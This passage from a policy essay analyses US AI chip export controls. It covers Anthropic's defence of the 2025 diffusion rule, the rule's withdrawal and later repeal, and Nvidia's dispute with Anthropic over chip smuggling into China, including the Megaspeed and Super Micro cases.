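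Ding also disputes that a large American lead makes AI safer. He cites a formal model of AI races by Armstrong and colleagues, in which extra competitors increase the danger when AI is weak but can reduce it when AI is strong. He adds that tighter chip controls will damage the cooperation with China on safety that Anthropic says it wants, especially if governments come to rely on devices inside chips to check that both sides keep an agreement. He accepts that the controls might still be justified but thinks Anthropic should acknowledge the damage.

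### If powerful AI comes late

Ding's most important argument is that if AI takes ten years or more to affect national power, the benefits of controls shrink and the risk that they push China to build its own advanced chips becomes more serious. The International Center for Law & Economics (2025), which had looked at both sides of the debate, called the timeline question "fundamental".

At the Council on Foreign Relations, Amodei said that the controls "may even have" the effect of stimulating China. He put Nvidia about four years ahead of Huawei and expected the gap to close over "ten or twenty years", but he thought the controls were still worthwhile because the next ten years were the critical ones.

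**A toy example.** The following numbers are invented to show how the conclusion depends on the date. They are not a forecast.

- A country needs a million new chips a year to build and use powerful AI.
- In 2025 China makes 200,000 chips a year of its own.
- Under controls, China imports nothing. Its chipmakers have the whole market to themselves, so their output doubles every two years.
- Without controls, China imports a million chips a year. Its chipmakers struggle to compete with Nvidia, so their output doubles only every four years.

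After *n* years, China's yearly supply in millions of chips is therefore:

with controls: 0.2 × 2^(n/2)

without controls: 1 + 0.2 × 2^(n/4)

The only changed assumption in the last column of the table is that the Chinese government backs its own chipmakers so strongly that their output doubles every two years, even when Chinese companies can buy from Nvidia.

| Year powerful AI arrives | With controls | Without controls, slower Chinese industry | Without controls, equally fast Chinese industry |
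|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 0.4 million | 1.3 million | 1.4 million |
| 2031 | 1.6 million | 1.6 million | 2.6 million |
| 2035 | 6.4 million | 2.1 million | 7.4 million |

In this example, controls keep China well below the million chips it needs if powerful AI arrives in 2027. China passes that threshold despite the controls late in 2029, shortly before 2030, the latest date that Amodei gave ChinaTalk for the critical period. In 2031 the controls make no difference in the slower-industry case, and by 2035 they have left China with three times as many chips as it would otherwise have had. Washington has also lost its leverage by then, because without controls it could still have cut off a million imported chips in 2035 and left China with only 1.1 million of its own.

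The last column shows that a late date alone does not reverse the case for controls. Controls backfire only if they also make China's chip industry grow faster than it would have without them. If it would have grown just as fast, controls only become less useful over time, cutting China's supply by about 70 per cent in 2027 and about 14 per cent in 2035.

There is evidence for both versions. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* judges that the Biden-era controls "turbocharged" China's drive for self-reliance. But Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, found that the later decision to sell China H200s did not appear to be altering that drive, though it helped Chinese companies train frontier models in the short term. Both findings can be true if the 2022 controls sped up China's chip programme and no later concession could slow it down. In that case, much of the long-run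 damage that Ding describes can't be undone, and lifting the controls would give China more chips now without making it any more dependent on American ones later.

How fast China's chip industry can grow is also uncertain. Goujon and colleagues cite a Financial Times report that SMIC had doubled the share of usable chips from its Huawei Ascend line in a year, from 20 to 40 per cent. Japanese and Dutch companies were still servicing the machines already installed in Chinese factories, and the analysts warned that the time the United States was gaining "could be evaporating" each month. But they did not expect Huawei's stockpile of foreign memory chips to last, so China would also have to learn to make its own. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* concludes that controls can still help, provided Washington prevents large-scale smuggling and stops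 Huawei and SMIC from offering a viable alternative to Nvidia.

By 2026 some analysts thought the drawbacks of export controls already outweighed the benefits. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* notes that the Chinese company Zhipu used only domestic chips to produce GLM-5, a model that codes about as well as American ones. It argues that further scaling looks less promising and that controls would leave the high end of the Chinese market to increasingly capable Chinese chips. However, one good model does not show that Chinese factories can make enough chips for the whole country, and AI's progress in mathematics that year casts doubt on the claim about scaling.

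The forum post *Chip Production Policy Won't Matter as Much as You'd Think* argues that chip policy matters little regardless of when powerful AI arrives. If it is coming soon, new policy is too late, and if it is far off, the winner will be the country that gets the most benefit from AI. After discussion with readers, the post's author conceded that export controls on chips probably do matter, even if policies to build more chip factories do not. A ban on chip sales limits a rival's supply almost at once, while new factories and bans on selling chipmaking machines take years to have an effect.

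A Chinese AI engineer wrote in a rebuttal to Amodei, translated in Geopolitechs' *The Global Diffusion of AI Is Now Irreversible*, that export controls may change the pace of the competition but will not stop the world from moving toward more advanced AI. Amodei agreed that China would probably catch up in chips, but he and the engineer disagreed about whether anything decisive would happen first.

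## Anthropic's defence of the diffusion rule, April 2025

In spring 2025 the Trump administration had to decide whether to keep the diffusion rule, which made the timing of powerful AI a practical question. On 29 April Anthropic sent the Commerce Department a long comment defending the rule. The company cited Amodei's essays and asked officials not to pause the rule while revising it. Two weeks later officials announced that they were withdrawing the rule.

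### How the rule worked

The Bureau of Industry and Security released the rule on 13 January 2025 and published it two days later. It took effect immediately, but exporters did not have to comply with most of it until 15 May. In its *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, the bureau told companies that they could immediately use the parts that loosened existing controls.

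Until then, companies had needed licences to send advanced chips to China and a few dozen other countries. The new rule extended this requirement to the whole world, with exceptions. Tier I was 18 close partners of the United States, such as Britain, Japan, Taiwan and the Netherlands, which could buy as many chips as they liked. Tier III was China, Russia and other countries under US arms embargoes, where BIS would refuse licences by default. Tier II was the remaining 120 or so countries, including India, Israel, Switzerland and Yemen.

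BIS gave each Tier II country a cap for the years 2025 to 2027. It measured the cap in total processing performance, the score it already used to decide which chips needed a licence. CSIS converts the cap to 49,901 H100s, worth about $1.25 billion. Chips could reach a Tier II country in four ways, only one of which used up the cap:

| Route | Who could use it | Limit | Uses up the country's cap? |
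|---|---|---|---|
| Small order | Companies in Tier II | About 1,700 H100s per company per year, with notice to BIS | No |
| Ordinary licence | Companies without an authorisation | Whatever remained of the country's cap | Yes |
| National authorisation | Approved data-centre operators from outside Tier III | About 100,000 H100s per company by the end of 2025, rising to 320,000 by the end of 2027 | No |
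| Universal authorisation | Approved data-centre operators from the United States and Tier I | 7 per cent of the company's AI computing power in any one Tier II country, and 25 per cent in all of them together | No |

An American operator with the universal authorisation also had to keep at least half of its AI computing power in the United States. It had to meet 19 requirements, including staff vetting, secure transport of chips and limits on how fast anyone could copy data out. Applicants for the national authorisation also had to show that they were removing Chinese suppliers from their data centres. A government could double its country's cap by signing an agreement with Washington, according to *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), an article from the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank.

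The caps mainly limited how much computing power any one country could gather. Across some 120 countries, they added up to about six million H100s, far more than most of those countries would ever buy. They also allowed fewer chips as chips improved, because a more powerful chip used up more of the cap. CSIS calculates that 50,000 H100s equal about 22,000 of Nvidia's B200s, or 13,000 of its GB300s.

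The rule also controlled model weights for the first time. A company needed a licence to export a model's weights if it had not published them and training had taken more than 10²⁶ operations, about 30 times what Epoch AI estimates DeepSeek used for V3. A developer could therefore avoid the control by publishing the weights. CSIS thought this would encourage Tier II countries to build on open models, where China was strongest.

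### Anthropic's submission in March

In a February interview, Amodei said the rule was of "less immediate concern to me because it's farther up in the supply chain" (quoted by Jones, 2025, in *Anthropic looks to chip and energy strength to secure American AI dominance*). On 6 March, in its submission on the AI Action Plan, Anthropic (2025) treated the rule as something to build on but did not explicitly ask the government to keep it.

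The company made four requests about chips:

- Washington should control the H20, which Anthropic called a loophole.
- Countries with a high risk of smuggling should have to sign an agreement with the United States before hosting data centres with more than 50,000 American chips. They would align their export controls with Washington's, act against smuggling and stop their companies working with the Chinese military.
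- BIS should lower the limit of about 1,700 H100s for orders without a licence.
- BIS should get more money for enforcement.

Anthropic took its definition of powerful AI from "Machines of Loving Grace" but listed only four of the essay's six properties. It left out the claims that the computers used for training could run millions of copies of the model and that those copies could cooperate. It kept the phrase "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", but an official who had not read the essay would have learned little about why the number of chips matters so much.

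Anthropic forecast in the submission that such systems "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027", which is more cautious than the wording Redwood Research quoted. However, Anthropic also wrote in the introduction, without qualification, that powerful AI "will be built during this Administration", which ends in January 2029.

### The comment of 29 April

By the end of April, Anthropic supported the rule much more strongly. Its *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) calls the rule "essential to winning strategic competition with China". The government had banned the H20 earlier that month, so Anthropic dropped its request for a ban, praised the decision and concentrated on the rule.

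Anthropic's first demand was that the administration keep the rule in force, with its deadlines unchanged, while making any revisions. It argued that a delay would be dangerous when powerful AI "could be only 18-36 months away", which, counted from the date of the comment, means between late October 2026 and late April 2028. It also wrote that powerful AI "may emerge by 2027" and that the first nation to develop it "will gain a decisive strategic advantage". In his DeepSeek essay, Amodei had said only that the United States and its allies "might" take a lasting lead.

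BIS had planned on a similar timescale, setting caps only up to 2027 and leaving later years open. CSIS thought that Washington might accept alienating Tier II countries if it believed AGI was two to three years away, but that the rule could be self-defeating if the aim was lasting control of the world's AI infrastructure.

As evidence about delay, Anthropic cited Chinese companies' orders for 1.3 million H20s, worth $16 billion, before the April ban. These orders show that buyers hurry when they expect a restriction, but they don't measure how many chips were reaching China through Tier II countries, the route the diffusion rule would have narrowed. One of the smuggling cases Anthropic cited involved 53,000 chips worth $12 million. At about $226 each, they cannot have been the kind of AI chip that the rule covered.

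Three of the comment's 53 footnotes cite Amodei's essays. Two cite "Machines of Loving Grace" on the benefits that powerful AI might bring and the five to ten years those benefits might take to arrive. The third cites the DeepSeek essay for the claim that Trump's first administration had "correctly diagnosed" the importance of AI in the competition with China. The forecast of 18 to 36 months, the most important number in the comment, has no footnote. Anthropic attributed its dates to "current research trajectories", so officials had no source to check.

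Anthropic otherwise repeated its March requests with some changes. It now suggested letting Tier II countries with secure data centres move up a tier or obtain more chips, and it wanted the agreements with high-risk countries to cover remote access from China as well as smuggling.

Anthropic's strongest argument was for lowering the number of chips a company could buy without a licence. The rule would have allowed about 1,700 H100s a year, 83 per cent as many chips as the 2,048 H800s DeepSeek had used to train V3. Thirty shell companies, each buying the maximum, could have obtained more chips in one year than their country's cap allowed in three. Anthropic did not propose a new limit and wanted the four government departments that review licences to choose one.

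### Chinese training compute

Anthropic argued that the existing controls had "seemingly slowed" Chinese labs. It wrote that since late 2021, American labs had increased their training compute fivefold each year and Chinese labs only threefold.

These figures are rounded from Epoch AI's, which show growth of 4.8 times a year outside China and 2.9 times within it. Epoch AI compared China with the rest of the world, so "American labs" is Anthropic's interpretation, although American companies trained most of the largest models. The rates also depend on which models are counted. If only the largest model on each side counts, they are 4.2 and 3.1. Over three years, the first pair of rates widens the gap by a factor of about 4.5 and the second by about 2.5.

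The dates are a bigger problem for Anthropic's explanation, because the Chinese slowdown started in late 2021 and Washington first restricted Nvidia's AI chips in August 2022. Even then, Chinese companies could keep using the A100s they already had, and they could buy H800s until October 2023. A slowdown caused by the controls should have appeared later. Chinese labs had also been growing very fast from a low base before 2021, a pace that is hard to sustain near the frontier with or without controls. The controls may have prolonged the slowdown, but the figures don't distinguish their effect from that of other causes.

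Anthropic also warned that, by 2027, training on older chips that the rules allowed could cost ten times as much as training on current ones, a figure it took from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS). Its public summary, *Securing America's compute advantage* (2025), linked the figure to the trend of computing power doubling every two years. At that rate, a tenfold gap takes about 6.6 years to open. For the gap to be that large in 2027, buyers would have to be using chips from about 2020, or to have started well behind, as China did with the weakened chips that Nvidia made for it.

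The summary is also less careful than the comment in its use of remarks by Liang Wenfeng. He had said that Chinese companies needed twice the computing power for the same results, and perhaps four times once gaps in data efficiency were included. In the summary, Anthropic attributed all of this to the chip restrictions, though better chips would not have closed a gap in data efficiency.

### Nvidia and Huawei chips compared by power use

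Anthropic compared how many calculations each company's chips perform per watt to show that Huawei could not replace Nvidia. The first two columns of figures below are Anthropic's inputs, and the last two are recalculated from them.

| Chip | Year | Trillion calculations a second | Power in watts | Trillion calculations a second per watt | Relative to the A100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 2020 | 312 | 400 | 0.78 | 1.00 |
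| Huawei Ascend 910 | 2019 | 320 | 350 | 0.91 | 1.17 |
| Nvidia GB200 | 2024 | 2,500 | 1,200 | 2.08 | 2.67 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 2024 | 780 | 750 | 1.04 | 1.33 |

Anthropic's arithmetic is right. Huawei's 910C achieves half the performance per watt of Nvidia's GB200. Nvidia improved performance per watt by 167 per cent between the A100 and the GB200, while Huawei improved it by 14 per cent between the 910 and the 910C.

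The table also shows that Huawei's 2019 chip was more efficient than the chip Nvidia released a year later. Huawei then fell behind, most likely because Washington cut it off from TSMC in 2020 and kept EUV machines out of China. That is good evidence for controls on chipmaking. It supports the diffusion rule less directly, by suggesting that Tier II countries would have found Huawei's chips a poor substitute.

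Performance per watt matters most where electricity is scarce or expensive, as in Singapore, and much less in China or the Gulf states. On the number of chips, Anthropic wrote that the share of Huawei's Ascend 910B chips that were usable had stayed at 20 per cent from 2020 to 2025. But the Financial Times, in a report cited by Rhodium Group's analysts, wrote that the share on SMIC's Ascend line had doubled to 40 per cent in a year.

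### Keeping data centres in America

Anthropic's other main argument was economic. The American share of world chip production had fallen from 40 per cent in 1990 to 12 per cent, and Chinese companies had come to dominate solar panels and batteries, which Americans had developed first. Anthropic thought AI data centres would also move abroad, because some foreign governments were offering American companies hundreds of billions of dollars in investment and energy. In its view, the United States could depend on computing power abroad within three to five years.

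The diffusion rule was meant to limit how much AI computing power moved abroad. It required American operators to keep half of theirs at home, and its caps stopped foreign governments from attracting the largest projects. Nvidia could not make enough chips for everyone, so each one sent abroad was one fewer for American data centres. Anthropic concluded that foreign governments would have to invest in American infrastructure if they wanted large amounts of advanced compute. The company needed chips itself, and the rule would have left more of them for American buyers.

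Chinese companies own the solar and battery factories that Anthropic had in mind. A Microsoft data centre in Malaysia or Abu Dhabi that runs on Nvidia chips is a different kind of loss, because Washington can still cut off its supply of new chips. There was also little sign that the move abroad had started. CSIS, using SemiAnalysis data, estimated that the United States had more than half of the world's AI data-centre capacity, and that it and the Tier I countries together had more than three-quarters. The rule would have preserved the existing distribution rather than reversed a decline.

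The argument is stronger as a warning about security. In its March submission, Anthropic pointed out that model weights stored in an authoritarian country are exposed to theft, and that the country's government could use the data centre to put pressure on the company. The remedy it emphasised then was building 50 gigawatts of new domestic power capacity for AI by 2027, so that companies would not have to go abroad for electricity. Caps do not remove that reason to leave and only block some destinations.

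### Opponents and supporters

Nvidia was the most prominent company to speak out against the rule, according to Kharon, a firm that researches sanctions and trade risks. The rule's caps limited how many chips Nvidia could sell in most of the world. Nvidia publicly attacked Anthropic shortly after Anthropic's April comment.

At the end of February, Microsoft's *The Trump administration can avoid a strategic misstep* praised Vice President Vance for wanting to bring American AI to the rest of the world and presented the rule as a last-minute Biden measure. Microsoft accepted the need for security provisions but thought that the rule "goes beyond what's needed", as Jones reported. Yet the rule would also have helped Microsoft. CSIS expected local operators in Tier II, short of chips and with loans to repay, to lease their buildings to large American cloud companies that already had authorisations.

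Oracle had more to lose because it planned to invest $6.5 billion in Malaysia, which would probably have taken it over the limit of 7 per cent in one country. Glueck had published two posts against the rule before its release, and he wrote a third in February.

Tier II governments objected to their status as well as to the chip caps. India and Israel complained that Washington had left them out of the favoured group, according to Carnegie Endowment authors, and CSIS expected Poland and the Baltic states to feel slighted after their strong support for American security policy. Malaysia stood to lose the most. Its data-centre capacity was forecast to grow from 100 megawatts in 2023 to about 3.5 gigawatts in 2027. BIS was partly trying to address this boom, in which ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, expected to lease 628 megawatts, about 18 per cent of the forecast total.

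The rule was an improvement for some Tier II countries. Buyers in the Gulf and Central Asia had needed a licence for any advanced chip since 2023, and they could now place small orders without one. CSIS thought the United Arab Emirates would welcome the clarity.

Others wanted to keep the system but change it. CNAS's *Five Objectives to Guide U.S. AI Diffusion* (2025), a comment sent the same day as Anthropic's, similarly warns that "even short pauses" could lead to stockpiling and smuggling. CNAS endorsed the rule's aims more than its details. It recommended keeping something like the caps for countries that could overtake the United States, naming the UAE and Saudi Arabia, and urged officials not to write rules that BIS could not enforce. If the administration dropped the controls on model weights, CNAS wanted to require cloud companies to identify customers who rented enough computing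 power to train a frontier model.

A Carnegie paper made more detailed proposals on 8 May. It proposed moving Israel, Poland, Switzerland and the whole European Union into the favoured group, giving India a higher cap and dropping the 7 per cent limit. It agreed with Anthropic about small orders and suggested a limit of about 300 H100s, so that a smuggler would need 167 shell companies instead of 30 to get around the national cap. However, it also proposed doubling the limit every year for three years to allow for better chips, which would have taken it to 2,400, well above the original figure.

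They also considered what would happen without a general rule. If Washington only added controls for the countries where smugglers were active, smuggling would move elsewhere, as it had moved to Southeast Asia after the 2023 controls on the Middle East and Central Asia. Washington also would not have enough officials to negotiate with every government separately. The Biden administration had needed months to help broker one deal between Microsoft and the Emirati company G42.

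### The withdrawal

CSIS had predicted that Trump would probably embrace and expand the rule. Instead, on 13 May, the Commerce Department announced that it was rescinding the rule and told its enforcement staff not to apply it. Companies would have had to start complying on 15 May. Faegre Drinker's *U.S. Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025) listed the same date as the end of the public comment period, so officials had decided before it closed.

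According to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), the rule would have "stifled American innovation", burdened companies with new requirements and damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". Jeffery Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS, called Biden's AI policies "ill-conceived and counterproductive". BIS also described the rule as "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and promised a much simpler one, according to Jenner & Block's *What’s Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*.

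Kharon observed that these were the industry's criticisms. The complaint about complexity was reasonable, and Carnegie researchers who wanted to keep the tiers had said much the same. Kessler promised to keep the technology from adversaries, and BIS issued guidance that day on Huawei's chips, smuggling and the use of American chips to train Chinese models. But officials did not discuss when powerful AI might arrive or whether data centres would move abroad, which had been the basis for most of Anthropic's case.

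The essays had little visible influence on the outcome. Anthropic took its definition of powerful AI and some of its claims about benefits and strategy from them. But officials did not mention them when announcing the rule's withdrawal, and the administration did the opposite of what Anthropic had asked. Amodei's 2025 texts also came too late to shape the rule. The April ban on the H20 did match one of Anthropic's requests, but others, including Ege Erdil of Epoch AI, had also recommended it, and there is no public evidence of whose advice mattered.

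### Eighteen months without a repeal

The May announcement did not repeal the rule. An agency normally has to publish a new regulation to remove an old one, and BIS had only said in a press release that it planned to. A company that ignored the rule could rely only on that press release. In June Felice Laird, a trade consultant and former Commerce Department official, said she would tell a client "to comply with the rules as they are published", according to Export Compliance Daily's *State of BIS AI Chip Controls Is Incredibly Unclear Industry Officials Say* (2025).

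The administration drafted a replacement and sent it to other agencies for review in February 2026, but withdrew it in March, Tom's Hardware reported. In May 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO) answered a question from Senator Elizabeth Warren about the original rule's status. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) concludes that the rule was still legally in effect a year after the announcement. GAO also found that the decision not to enforce the rule was itself a rule, which the Commerce Department should have submitted to Congress before it took effect. The department had argued that it was only explaining how it would use its discretion.

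The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) formally repealed the diffusion rule on 19 November 2026, in a regulation mainly about remote access. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) states that the government had never enforced the diffusion rule. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), BIS removed the control on model weights and several licence exceptions, but kept an exception for chip manufacturing and the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips.

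## Nvidia's reply and the charge of commercial interest

On 30 April 2025, Anthropic published a summary of the comment it had sent to the Commerce Department the day before. It wrote that smugglers had hidden processors "in prosthetic baby bumps" and packed GPUs "alongside live lobsters". Within a day, an Nvidia spokesperson replied that American firms should innovate "rather than tell tall tales that large, heavy, and sensitive electronics are somehow smuggled" in such ways, and added that "America cannot manipulate regulators to capture victory in AI", as quoted in TechRepublic's *Lobsters, Prosthetics, AI Chips Smuggling … Oh My!* (2025).

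Nvidia disputed both Anthropic's evidence and its motives. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has since conceded that smugglers are getting the company's chips into China, but the dispute over motives continues. It involves several arguments, some much better than others.

### The baby bumps and the lobsters

Both incidents happened, but neither is a good example of AI chip smuggling. The National's *How lobsters and prosthetic baby bumps entered the AI chip export debate* (2025) traced the first to a 2022 story on the hardware site WCCF Tech. A woman had tried to enter China with 202 Intel processors under a false pregnant belly, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang finally admits Nvidia chips were smuggled into China* (2026). They were Alder Lake chips, which go into ordinary personal computers. In the second incident, Hong Kong customs officers arrested two people in 2023 with 70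 "computer display cards" and about 280 kilograms of lobsters. The headline Anthropic cited called the cards Nvidia GPUs, but nothing in these accounts suggests they were data-centre chips.

Anthropic's full comment gave its sources in footnotes, so an official could have found all this out in a few minutes. The summary had no such detail, and most readers would have assumed that the smugglers were carrying AI chips. Nvidia's reply was misleading too. Nvidia was right that people don't hide servers under dresses, but Anthropic had written about processors and GPUs, and the customs arrests were real.

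The comment's case of 53,000 chips at about $226 each was also weak evidence. Anthropic itself valued 1,700 H100s at about $40 million, or roughly $23,500 each, which is about a hundred times as much. The smuggling also ran from August 2020 to August 2023, and the United States had not yet restricted Nvidia's AI chips during the first two years.

Anthropic's comment gave one sentence to a strong example, the allegation by Singaporean prosecutors that local firms arranged a $390 million scheme to transfer servers with Nvidia chips to DeepSeek. Nvidia's statement did not mention this case. Anthropic's summary included the story of chips smuggled with live lobsters, which was easy for Nvidia to mock.

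An Anthropic spokesperson replied that "national security is bigger than the interest of any single company" and pointed to the "well-documented" use of shell companies (Nolan, 2025, *Nvidia slams Anthropic for telling ‘tall tales’*). Two weeks later in Taipei, Huang went further than his company had, saying, "There's no evidence of any AI chip diversion." *Nvidia CEO sees no evidence of AI chip diversion into China* (Droulers, 2025) quotes his explanation that a Grace Blackwell system, Nvidia's flagship product, weighs nearly two tons, so "you're not going to be putting that in your pocket". He also said that customers wanted to keep buying from Nvidia and so monitored themselves carefully.

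A server's weight makes it hard to smuggle in a suitcase, but prosecutors say companies moved the large shipments using freight forwarders and false paperwork, so weight would not have been much of a problem.

### $2.5 billion of servers

On 19 March 2026 US prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to divert American-made AI servers to China. According to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* (2026), they used false documents, a pass-through company and "staged dummy servers to mislead inspectors". In the indictment, prosecutors valued the servers at $2.5 billion or more. One of the three, Yih-Shyan Liaw, was a co-founder, director and senior vice president of Super Micro Computer, a large server maker. Singh, Freifeld and Nellis of Reuters reported that Super Micro was not a defendant and that the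 company said it had cooperated.

Fortune (2026) reported that the servers contained H200 and B200 chips. Prosecutors say the defendants sent them through a company in Southeast Asia, filled a warehouse with thousands of fakes for the auditors to count, and used hair dryers to peel shipping labels off the real packages so they could put them on the fakes. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, according to Fortune.

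Converge Digest, a trade publication, drew attention to the dates in the indictment. Prosecutors allege that about $510 million of the servers went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. If they are right, the scheme was at its busiest when Nvidia issued its "tall tales" statement and shortly before Huang's interview in Taipei.

The researcher Erich Grunewald offers a way to test the allegation without relying on prosecutors or Nvidia. In *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (2026), he notes that a Bangkok firm reportedly received about $2.5 billion of servers in this case. The servers would have needed more than 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity, and all of Thailand has only a few hundred. This makes it hard to believe that they stayed in Thailand, though it does not prove where they went.

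### Megaspeed and Huang's change of position

The second large case concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought Nvidia servers and rented them to Chinese companies, including Alibaba. Renting was generally legal as long as neither the chips' owner nor its ultimate parent was headquartered in China. Investigators want to know whether some of the chips also ended up in China.

The Department of Justice (2026) described the history of the Megaspeed investigation in a joint statement with the Commerce Department on 17 November 2026. Commerce opened its investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. In June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and American and Singaporean officials inspected the company. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation. The statement announced no charges against Megaspeed, which denies smuggling.

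Bloomberg found that Megaspeed imported another $787 million of Nvidia chips after Nvidia says it stopped selling to the company directly (Stanciuc, 2026, *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*). Grunewald puts Megaspeed's total imports from 2023 to November 2025 at 136,000 chips or more, worth at least $4.6 billion. When Nvidia audited Megaspeed in late 2025, it found about 86,000 chips. It later said that visits to more warehouses had accounted for "substantially" all of the rest, but did not say how many it had counted there.

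| Date | What Nvidia or Huang said | What was happening |
|---|---|---|
| 1 May 2025 | Anthropic is telling "tall tales" | Commerce had been investigating Megaspeed since 2024 |
| 17 May 2025 | "There's no evidence of any AI chip diversion" | Commerce asked Nvidia for its Megaspeed records that month |
| 29 October 2026 | Nvidia has "counted every one" of Megaspeed's chips | Nvidia's first audit had missed about 50,000 |
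| 3 December 2026 | "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" | The Justice Department was still investigating Megaspeed |

The October remark comes from *Nvidia CEO says ties with Megaspeed were normal* (2026). The last is from Huang's testimony to the Senate Banking Committee, which NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) calls his first public acknowledgement of smuggling. NPR also reports that Huang said he learned in 2024 that the government was investigating whether Megaspeed diverted chips. His denial in May 2025 may have been literally true, since an investigation is not proof, but it gave the public a very different impression.

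Huang still maintains that Nvidia has obeyed the export rules and never knowingly diverted a chip. He told the senators that the smuggling happens "somewhere down the road, from our customers' customers' customer". He also said Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips but was still investigating, according to AP's *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). That is hard to reconcile with having counted every chip, as is his account of the inspections, in which Nvidia "got the impression they didn't want us to look at all the boxes".

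### How much smuggling there is

By November 2026, prosecutors had charged 17 people in six investigations involving billions of dollars' worth of chips. Grunewald also cites a report by The Information that a former Megaspeed executive helped arrange at least $7.5 billion of shipments containing about 240,000 banned chips. The report relied on two people who know her. Nobody knows how far these shipments overlap with Megaspeed's own purchases, so adding the figures together could count some chips twice.

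If The Information's sources are right, one smuggling network came close to the $10 billion that Amodei thought smugglers would struggle to hide. The number of smuggled chips is still far below the "millions" in his DeepSeek essay, but China also gets compute by accessing chips remotely. Grunewald estimates that smuggled and remotely accessed chips together make up almost half of China's AI compute.

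Anthropic was therefore right about smuggling, and Nvidia was wrong. But Anthropic had cited smuggling as a reason to keep and tighten the controls while also claiming that the controls had slowed Chinese labs. The more chips are smuggled into China, the stronger the case for better enforcement and the weaker the claim that the existing controls have held China back.

The smuggling is also relevant to Nvidia's argument that China doesn't need American chips. In spring 2025 Huang called Huawei "incredible in computing and network technology" and said China was "not behind". If Huawei could supply enough chips as good as Nvidia's, smugglers would have little reason to set up a warehouse of fake servers to import Nvidia's.

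### What Anthropic stood to gain

TechSpot states as fact that Anthropic wanted to keep Nvidia's chips in the United States "to ensure a steady supply and limit competition". These two benefits work through different mechanisms.

Anthropic does benefit from weaker competitors. DeepSeek had sharply undercut American prices, and a Chinese lab with fewer chips can train fewer models and serve fewer customers. But Anthropic shares this benefit with OpenAI, Google and every other American developer, most of which campaigned much less for controls. Controls also do not affect Chinese models already on the internet, which an American company can download and run on American chips.

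We can't infer Anthropic's motive from this benefit alone. The company says it wants controls because they will make Chinese AI weaker, which would also help it commercially. Any version of the policy that worked would benefit Anthropic, whether its leaders cared about national security, money or both.

Chip supply is a more telling case because Anthropic made the commercial point itself. In its April comment, it wrote that American labs' compute was "constrained by supply" and cited reports of executives "begging" for chips. If Nvidia can make only a limited number, a buyer who drops out leaves more for the others, probably at a lower price. The H20 needed the same scarce memory and factory time as the H100, so the capacity used for a million H20s could have made hundreds of thousands of better chips for American customers.

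Huang answered in May 2025 that "with proper forecasting" Nvidia could build enough for everyone. That may be true over several years, since suppliers expand when they expect orders, but it was less true in 2025, when American companies were already waiting for chips. Anthropic's interest in scarce chips is also a public concern. In December 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren asked why Nvidia wanted to favour Chinese manufacturers over American companies that needed its chips.

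The H20 ban could have freed a good deal of capacity. The diffusion rule's country caps would have freed much less, because few countries were likely to reach them.

Some critics focus on Anthropic's investors. Amazon and Google have put billions of dollars into the company, and both design AI chips that compete with Nvidia's. Anthropic uses both Amazon's Trainium and Google's tensor processing unit (TPU). Anything that hurts Nvidia might therefore seem to help Anthropic's backers.

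This is the weakest of the objections. Export limits apply to any chip above the performance thresholds, whoever designed it. When Nvidia loses a sale in China, Huawei is most likely to gain, since Amazon and Google mostly rent out their chips in their own data centres. The diffusion rule would also have restricted where Amazon and Google could build abroad, although it would have protected them from smaller cloud providers that could not get an authorisation. Google, one of Anthropic's largest investors, disagreed with Anthropic on this question and had asked the government not to burden American cloud companies.

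### Regulatory capture and former officials

In October 2025 David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of using fear of AI to pursue regulatory capture. Economists use the term for an agency that comes to serve the industry it is supposed to regulate. Sacks used it slightly differently, to mean that Anthropic was promoting rules that would hurt its smaller competitors.

His main target was regulation of AI developers, especially by the states, and Amodei's reply that month, published by Anthropic, dealt mostly with the same subject. Amodei pointed out that SB 53, the California safety law Anthropic had supported, exempts developers with annual revenue below $500 million. Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption. He added that start-ups were among the company's most important customers. The exemption is in the text of the law, and it answers the charge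 about small AI developers fairly well.

The reply does not settle the question for chip controls, about which Nvidia had made a similar charge. Sacks's argument does not apply directly to chip controls, because they don't impose compliance costs on American AI start-ups. It applies somewhat better to the diffusion rule, because a smaller cloud operator might have found the security requirements too expensive to meet. But the administration's reasons for withdrawing the rule suggest that industry influence also worked against the controls.

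Anthropic has also hired people who used to make the policies it defends. Tarun Chhabra, who testified for the company in December 2025, had overseen technology policy at Joe Biden's National Security Council. He told senators that the Biden administration had acted too slowly, although he might have been expected to defend rules he had worked on. He may also have more influence with his former colleagues than an outsider would.

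Amodei answered that every major AI company hires policy experts from both parties, and that Anthropic's advisory council includes senior officials from the first Trump administration. This shows that the practice is common, but not that it is harmless. It is more useful to know that Washington imposed its first controls on Nvidia's AI chips in 2022, before Anthropic had released a product. The company therefore did not create the policy, whatever its influence on later rules.

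### What Anthropic gave up

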